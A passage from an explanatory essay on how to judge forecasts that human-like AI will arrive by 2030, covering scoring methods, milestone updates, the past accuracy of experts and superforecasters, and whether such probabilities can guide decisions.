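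Coherence checks are cheap and catch careless forecasters, but they can't catch a confident person whose numbers fit together and are all wrong.

### Milestones on the way to 2030

Shorter-range questions can test a forecast sooner, provided that the forecaster says in advance how the answers would affect the main figure. Nadia said she would move to about 40 percent if independent testers found, by the end of 2027, that AI was doing more than half of the research at a leading AI company. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance of this finding if human-like AI is coming by the end of 2030, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. (Both figures are fairly low because outside testers rarely get to see enough of a company's work.)

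Her overall chance of the finding is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 25 percent. Bayes' rule then gives her new forecast for 2030:

- If testers report the finding, 0.25 × 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 40 percent.
- If they don't, 0.25 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 20 percent.

By January 2028, observers could grade her 25 percent forecast for the milestone and see whether she had updated as promised. If testers reported the finding and she stayed at 25 percent, she would need to explain why to readers.

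The milestone has to be much more likely if human-like AI is coming by 2030 than if it isn't, or the reverse. Suppose Nadia gives AI a 90 percent chance of setting a new record on some popular test in 2027 if human-like AI is coming by 2030, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. A new record would then raise her forecast only from 25 to 27 percent. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for selecting questions whose answers aren't almost certain and on which more research should change the forecast. Those instructions would help to exclude milestones like this one.

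Even a surprising test result may be poor evidence of human-like AI. Test questions can leak into a model's training data. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57 percent of the time on a widely used multiple-choice test, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before. Companies can also prepare a model for a particular test. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public chatbot ranking was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the version it released. A forecaster who relied on that ranking would have been responding partly to Meta's choice of version.

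Sarma and colleagues doubt one can assume that people who forecast milestones well also forecast human-like AI well, because a forecaster can be well calibrated on precise short-term questions but badly calibrated on vague, distant ones.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term dangers, including the danger from AI. So a reader who trusted only the most accurate participants would still not know which side to take. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. Short-range questions therefore can't do much to show which group forecasts better,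 because both groups give similar answers.

Milestones are still of some use for 2030, which is much closer than the dates in most of those long-range questions. Someone who has been badly wrong about AI every year since 2022 should have less influence on anyone's estimate for 2030. But a good record on milestones is only moderate evidence of a good forecast for an event that has never happened.

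### Revisions

Readers can also check a forecaster by looking at how she revises her estimates. Nadia's expected increases and decreases have to cancel out, so nobody should be able to predict the average direction of her next revision from her earlier ones. A forecaster who repeatedly moves up 3 points after good news, then up again months later without further news, is probably reacting too slowly.

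Repeated changes to a forecast in the same direction are easy to misread, though. AI Impacts' combined 50 percent date for HLMI moved earlier in each of the three rounds after the first. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time even if each direction were equally likely, and different people answered in each round. A long series of small falls can also be reasonable, like the steady fall in Nadia's figure if nothing happens.

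The size of the revisions offers another check. If revisions are unpredictable, then the squares of all the changes from now until the outcome should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is today's forecast. For Nadia's 25 percent this is 0.1875, the same as her expected Brier score. (The changes lead from her first forecast to the final 0 or 1, and because they are unpredictable, the cross terms average out to zero when one squares the total.)

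The Metaculus crowd's estimate for the end of 2030 was roughly 31 percent in February 2026, which gives an expected total of about 0.21 for the squared changes in its forecast. Its rise to 51 percent by the middle of the year contributed 0.04, just under a fifth of that total. One such jump is no cause for concern. If the crowd moved by 20 points every four months for four years, the total would reach 0.48, and it would most likely be overreacting to news. A single forecast can exceed its expected total by bad luck, so this check works best across many questions. It also can't detect a forecaster who never changes a number and happens to be right.

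### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters now instead of in 2031. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into two groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and a smaller squared error earns a larger prize. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to forecast the event itself as accurately as possible.

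Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would win $100 each. They told a second group that the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the prizes would go to people chosen at random.

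The median participant's error, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average, was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with random prizes. Lower is better, so the two scoring methods did about equally well, and both did better than random prizes, which gave no incentive for accuracy. Brier scoring did slightly better on a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates.

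That is encouraging, but the experiment wasn't much like a forecast of human-like AI. The questions resolved within four weeks. Lehmann (2024) also points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the participants were predicting the answers of a separate expert panel rather than those of their peers. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which gave them a stronger reason to look for the truth themselves. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this general kind, Lehmann thinks the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

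Private information is the biggest difficulty in using reciprocal scoring for AI forecasts. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased model and now gives human-like AI by 2030 a 60 percent chance. If she expects the other group to say 20 percent, reciprocal scoring rewards her for saying 20. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This helps with facts that are public but hard to find, such as those in an obscure foreign-language article, but not with trade secrets.

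Forecasters could also save effort by all copying the latest Metaculus figure. They would predict each other accurately, but nobody would learn anything. Karger and colleagues think organisers can prevent this by recruiting at least some people the others know to be diligent, and by making everyone explain their reasoning. However, the method doesn't correct mistakes that both groups share. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the benefits of such methods may extend only one to five years ahead, a range that just includes a 2030 deadline.

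### If nobody can agree on what happened

Nadia may not be able to score her forecast even after 2030. Testing her definition properly would mean comparing AI with the professionals of 2025 in hundreds of occupations, and by 2031 nobody will be able to measure those professionals as they were. Sarma and colleagues note that existing comparisons between AI and people often rely on poor measurements of the people. A company might also have built a qualifying system in 2030 without selling it, or sold one whose cost per task depended on how it was calculated.

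If the organisers can't decide, they may cancel the question. This can distort forecasts from the start. Suppose Nadia expects the following:

| | Clear verdict | Dispute, no score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like AI exists by the end of 2030 | 15% | 10% |
| It doesn't | 65% | 10% |

Her true belief is 25 percent, but she will receive a score only if there is a clear verdict, and a dispute is more likely if human-like AI arrives (10 in 25) than if it doesn't (10 in 75). Among the cases with a clear verdict, the chance of human-like AI is 15 ÷ 80, or 19 percent, so she would expect a better score by publishing 19. Lehmann explains that a proper rule still rewards honesty if there is a fixed chance that nobody will grade the forecast, but here that chance depends on the outcome. In Lehmann's extreme case, a company will pay a forecaster only if the company survives the quarter, so the forecaster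 should always report a zero chance of bankruptcy.

Splitting the question into parts reduces the risk, because people can still score the forecast for programmers if they disagree about accountants. Nadia could also name an arbiter who must answer yes or no by the end of 2031, using whatever evidence exists. This would guarantee a score, but her forecast would be partly about the arbiter, just as the tournament's question is partly about Bostrom and LEAP's is partly about its panel.

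## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

In the 1960s, some leading AI researchers expected human-level machines far too soon. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's scores on difficult tests would rise, and superforecasters have usually been further off than AI experts. Company leaders have tended to predict dates that were too early, though sometimes only by months. People who expected little change in the wider economy have been right so far.

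### Predictions from 1965 to 2016

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can do. No machine came close by 1985. Critics often cite Simon to argue that AI researchers always promise too much and that today's forecasts must also be too early.

Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, checked this argument in 2016 by reading old predictions in context. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions. After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial uses. In a 1973 survey of British and American computer scientists, almost everyone expected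 human-level AI to take more than twenty years, so Simon's optimism wasn't typical of the field eight years after his prediction.

*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known study of old forecasts. They collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put that date 15 to 25 years after they were made. This range is suspiciously convenient for predictors, because it is close enough to interest people but far enough away that the predictor may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed.

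AI Impacts later traced Armstrong and Sotala's claim about experts to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. The clustering of dates is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a similar collection by AI Impacts, Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. Many of them had presumably read one another's work. Someone who said "15 to 25 years" in 2012 meant 2027 to 2037, so it is too early to call that prediction a failure.

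Muehlhauser accepts a milder version of the complaint. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier date seems to require a visible path to the technology and a later one seems overconfident. Judging by eye, he thought the median forecast had moved about a year later every year. That pattern has since broken, as the 50 percent date for HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

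Muehlhauser himself confidently forecast in 2016 that nobody would build a machine within ten years that could match the median worker in 95 percent of occupations. The ten years ended this summer, and he was right.

### Superforecasters against experts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, started a contest to predict AI's scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. Progress was much faster than the forecasters expected. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters underestimated it by the widest margin, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts did worse than the forecasters. Sarma and colleagues also found that machine learning researchers had improved by the contest's second year and superforecasters had not, so the two accounts may refer to different years.

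The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a clearer comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what later happened on four tests of AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
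| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than actually occurred. Experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. But the experts gave each of the four actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so multiplying these ratios as if the outcomes were independent, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. If the four count as one outcome of average strength, the evidence favours the experts by less than 3 to 1.

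The experts may have known less than their AI forecasts suggest. On the tournament's climate questions, they again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this time it made them less accurate. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Perhaps experts are optimistic about their own fields, and AI happened to progress fast enough to make optimistic forecasts more accurate.

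Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which made these rules hard to beat. The group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Muehlhauser cites a large review of past technology forecasts that also favoured extending trends over expert judgement.

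### A survey that was mostly right

Not every group underestimated AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of that year in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores here include those available for o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

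| Test | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of the forecast gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
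| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for Cybench was the least accurate. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

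Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Across the five tests, 81 percent of the ranges contained it. That is impressive, but everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, so the whole group could have done badly in a different year. Later forecasts were also more accurate on FrontierMath, where those made before o3 were about 30 percent too low and those made afterwards were about 10 percent too high.

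Respondents forecast revenue less accurately than test results. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58 percent of their 80 percent ranges contained it. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, and the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, the forecast would have been only $19.2 billion.

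The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

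These respondents were mostly people who follow AI closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI found that those who expected it later had predicted AI's test results slightly more accurately, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still think that test results are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

### Mathematics and long tasks

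AI progress has overtaken LEAP's forecasts much more quickly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more than most panelists expected. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, went out of date within weeks. In late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent just after the survey closed in December 2025. (One reader of the institute's post noted that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved 3 of the 15 between them. The jump was real but smaller than it sounds.)

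In spring 2026 the panel made another forecast, this time of METR's time horizon for 80 percent success. The best measured figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd dates this result to April, presumably because METR's chart places models by release date.

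The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, or 1.18 doublings, in the remaining 255 days of 2026, which implies one doubling every 216 days. METR's estimate of the doubling time was 197 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for the period since 2023. At the faster rate, the horizon would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The experts were therefore implicitly forecasting a return to the slower, older trend. Todd, who forecast 6 hours, says he had assumed the same in his earlier predictions, many of which fell halfway between the two trends. The Mythos figure is very uncertain, though.

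The AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey made the largest error. In December 2024, their median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years later, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. This Millennium Prize Problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

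Almost nobody predicted this. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. The median was about 20 percent for both experts and superforecasters. That looks far too low now, but it could still turn out to be a good forecast because of how the question is resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question follows the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. A solution must appear in a suitable publication and gain general acceptance, and at least two years must pass after publication. This process took seven years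 for the only problem solved before 2026. If it took as long for Navier–Stokes, the official answer for 2030 would be no.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, gave a 40 percent probability for 2030, twice the panel's median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. About 20 months later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them.

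### Comparing the groups

Todd's October 2026 review compares how well different groups forecast 18 months of AI progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and that AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. He suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

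He was also scoring his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had published an argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype, so he has an interest in finding that the optimists were right. But he does report his failures. Two of his five formal LEAP forecasts were far too slow. The other three were within the ranges he gave, though some of these concern dates that haven't arrived yet. One, that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

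His ranking fits the 2022 tournament's results on AI, but it doesn't mean that AI experts in general are good at forecasting AI progress. The researchers who said 2054 were also experts, and they missed by more than anyone. The people who did well in 2025 were those who followed AI progress month by month. Even Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, had to abandon her 2026 forecast for the time horizon within weeks.

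### Forecasts that ran too fast

Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. It wasn't, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. Musk was also "100%" sure that AI would surpass all humans combined by 2030. If he is wrong, he would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

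Dario Amodei's forecast about programming was early by much less. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger also counts this as a miss. But according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If his loose estimate is roughly right, Amodei's forecast came true at his own company about four months late. Most people would have understood him to mean programmers everywhere, for whom it took longer.

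Two more of his forecasts are nearly due. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI was six to twelve months away from handling most software engineering from start to finish, and that deadline is next month. A year earlier, he had predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts and counts only one as a success, a bet by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That record sounds much worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders, but the site picks the most prominent predictions and counts a missed deadline as a failure whether the forecast comes true four months or forty years late. The site also has no named author and uses two AI models to check its verdicts.

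*AI 2027* is the forecast that has been graded in the most detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its numbers for 2025 with events and found that progress was moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that speed, something the scenario put 21 months after its publication would take about 32 months. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, with the top score predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reaching only 74.5 percent.

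Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 percent by averaging by category. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The grade has also risen as more data came in. It was about 75 percent in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent in August.

In February, the speed-up of AI research by AI itself was behind the scenario's schedule. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. The new estimate rests on METR's study of Anthropic alone, but a reader who had moved their dates later because of the February grade would have had to move them earlier again within nine months.

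*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described its authors' most likely year for AGI rather than their medians, so the scenario was never meant as an average case. Most surprises on a large project cause delays, so forecasters have done well if events move at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in their most likely scenario. However, the authors graded their own work, and other people might have chosen different measures.

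### The economy

Todd, like most forecasters, expected that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it has not had one. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6 percent.

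How well AI can do a job and how much people use it for that job have differed before. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that AI didn't replace radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans, which was the subject of Hinton's claim. In a similar case, OpenAI's tool for buying things inside ChatGPT produced disappointing results in a trial with Walmart, according to Observer.

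Revenue is the big exception, because it has grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year that month. AI also assisted with slightly more work than expected. Most panelists thought it would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent.

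Forecasters deserve only a little credit for expecting a normal economy. The economy changes slowly in most years, so assuming that nothing changes would have been just as accurate. That assumption would remain accurate until the year human-like AI affected the economy.

### What the errors imply for 2030

If forecasters have kept underestimating AI, it is reasonable to move their AGI dates earlier, but there are several reasons to move them much less than a proportional correction would. In 2022, experts expected AI to take eight years to win an Olympiad gold medal, and it took three. LEAP's experts give AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, about 13 years from now, if it arrives this century. Shortening that wait in the same proportion would move the date to about 2031.

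Milestones that arrived early don't show that forecasters are usually too slow, because nobody can yet say which milestones will arrive late. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a 20 percent chance by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by 2030. About four will have happened by then, all years before their median dates, and someone who looked only at those four would conclude that the forecaster always predicts dates that are too late. The Olympiad and the Millennium problem are both early surprises of this kind. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date are a fairer test. On those, the AI Digest's respondents were about right, while LEAP's panelists underestimated progress.

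The misses also share causes. Suppose a reader starts with a 15 percent chance of human-like AI by 2030, and thinks forecasters are twice as likely to badly underestimate AI's performance on a test if human-like AI is coming by then as if it isn't. One bad miss would raise the estimate to 26 percent, and five independent misses would raise it to 85 percent. But AI improved on FrontierMath, the Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problem because companies found better ways to train models to reason and spent far more on doing so, so the five misses together should raise the estimate little more than one would.

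Researchers also choose tests that a computer can mark, and companies can train models on the same kind of problem. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which is supposed to resemble AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. LEAP's definition of AGI also covers office jobs in which nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. The date will depend on whichever required ability develops last, so a fast gain in mathematics is little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

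Progress in mathematics is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving test problems with known answers and having new ideas, but it turned out to be narrow. Other gaps that now look wide may also turn out to be narrow. Mathematics is probably the most favourable case for AI, though, because proofs are unusually easy to check. The record justifies a large shift towards earlier dates for a definition that covers mainly technical work with checkable results, and a smaller shift for HLMI, which also includes physical work.

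The date of a forecast also matters, because the forecaster may already have corrected for past errors. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been better since. The Metaculus crowd's 51 percent forecast dates from mid-2026, after most of these surprises, so moving it earlier because of them would count the same evidence twice. AI Impacts' latest answers predate nearly all of the surprises, so the case for correcting them is strongest. Whether to correct LEAP's dates is harder to judge. Its panelists had seen AI beat their forecasts throughout 2025, yet in the same survey that asked them about AGI, they still predicted a time horizon for December that AI had almost reached by May.

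## Is a number this uncertain of any use for decisions?

The accuracy record doesn't settle how much weight a figure for 2030 deserves, and some critics would give it none. The best-known argument is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). It addresses the chance that AI causes human extinction, not the chance that human-like AI arrives, but much of it applies to both.

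### The case against using the number

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar events, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking people to trust their judgement. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, though the answer might vary by 20 percent depending on which records they use. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which nobody has ever observed, by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have counted. AI forecasters have no comparable records or theory. Forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain rest on far shakier assumptions than asteroid models.

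That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of debate in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

A number can also make a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is especially bad in government, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. A government that stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would be doing them definite harm on the basis of a guess.

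Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against a 25 percent chance of human-like AI by 2030. Part of it concerns events so rare that no track record could reveal a bad forecaster. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score to reveal the flaw in a forecaster who was otherwise perfect but never went below 1 percent. It takes only about 130 forecasts to detect someone who says 25 percent when the true rate is 15 percent. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, and they don't object to companies using even the extinction figures.

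Their complaint about AGI forecasts is mostly about definitions. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of 96 percent for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question was about graduate exams. A better definition would fix that problem, but it wouldn't supply a set of similar events to base a forecast on. Published estimates for 2030 still range from about 1 percent to just over 50 percent.

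### Can anyone decide without a probability?

People who ignore the published figures still rely on probabilities when they make decisions. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, a book about foreign policy, points out that nobody can support a policy without believing it is likely enough to succeed that it is worth pursuing. A government that spends nothing on preparing for human-like AI is acting as if the chance were small or the preparation useless, and unless it states its estimate of that chance, nobody can criticise the estimate.

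Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, responds by asking how much. Their claim is also a forecast, and it is no better supported by a record of similar events than the forecasts they reject.

Numbers also make opinions easier to compare and track over time. Hickman's example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on 9 February Al Jazeera ran an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The Metaculus forecast was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, so a reader could at least see which way opinion was moving and how far. The example is a favourable one, because the question covered little more than a year and troops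 were visibly gathering.

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Space agencies would want to do different things if the chance of people reaching Mars by 2050 were 5 percent or 25 percent, yet "unlikely" covers both. He goes too far when he adds that someone with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. Someone equally ignorant about human-like AI could divide the future into arrival by 2030, later arrival and no arrival, and give each a third. (Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that one-off events can have probabilities. They just think these particular ones are bad.)

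In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether numbers mislead people, using experiments with 407 national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information. Critics of false precision had predicted the opposite. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly if they were poor at the task.

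That overconfidence can be severe. ScienceBlog reports that a later study, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), found that judgements given as completely certain were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two minutes of training produced a measurable improvement. So a decision-maker has more reason to worry about a forecaster who says 0 or 100 percent than about one who says 25 percent.

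Some critics reject weighing probabilities against costs. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, would instead choose whichever action best survives criticism. That is a good way to improve a plan, but one obvious criticism of an expensive plan is that nobody is likely to need it, and answering that criticism requires estimating a probability.

### When the number changes the decision

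In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. According to Friedman, their answers ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and Obama felt the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". But he only needed to know whether the chance was high enough to justify a raid. If any chance above 25 percent was enough, all the advisers' estimates supported going ahead.

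The same reasoning applies to human-like AI. Suppose preparing for it takes 1 unit of resources, such as a million dollars or a year of someone's career, and avoids a loss of 10 units if the AI arrives by the end of 2030. If the chance of that is p, preparing saves 10p units on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percent. In general, the threshold is the resources used to prepare divided by the loss that preparing would avoid.

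Two people who give 15 and 40 percent can stop arguing, at least about this decision, because both should prepare. Two people who give 5 and 25 percent do need to argue. At 5 percent, preparing costs 1 unit to save 0.5, and at 25 percent it saves 2.5. With other costs, different disagreements matter:

| Cost of preparing | Loss avoided | Threshold | Who should prepare, out of people at 5, 15, 25 and 40% |
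| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2% | All four |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | Those at 15, 25 and 40% |
| 1 | 5, because preparing prevents only half the damage | 20% | Those at 25 and 40% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | Only the one at 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | Nobody |

This is why it helps to work out the threshold before looking for a forecast, as a risk researcher suggested in a comment on Marcus's newsletter. The cost and the loss may be harder to estimate than the probability. If the loss could be anything from 2 to 50 units, the threshold for a plan costing 1 unit could be anywhere from 50 percent down to 2 percent, and a better forecast of AI wouldn't help much.

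Whether to act on an uncertain risk depends partly on what you would lose by avoiding it. 80,000 Hours argues that if 30 percent of experts say your plane is going to explode and 70 percent say it isn't, you shouldn't dismiss the risk and board because the experts disagree. That is right when skipping the flight would do little harm, but boarding might be sensible if it were the last plane out of a war zone.

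A bad forecast can also be worse than none. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) compares the expense of acting on an epidemic model with the expense of acting on how often outbreaks happened in the past. A model's score depends on the ratio of cost to loss, and it is negative when the historical frequencies would have been the better guide. Human-like AI has no historical frequencies, so the alternative to a forecast is whatever probability the decision-maker would otherwise have assumed, which in many organisations is probably zero.

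### Waiting for more information

The decision may not have to be made today, but waiting makes sense only if the estimate is likely to change. *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes an estimate from how much new information would change it.

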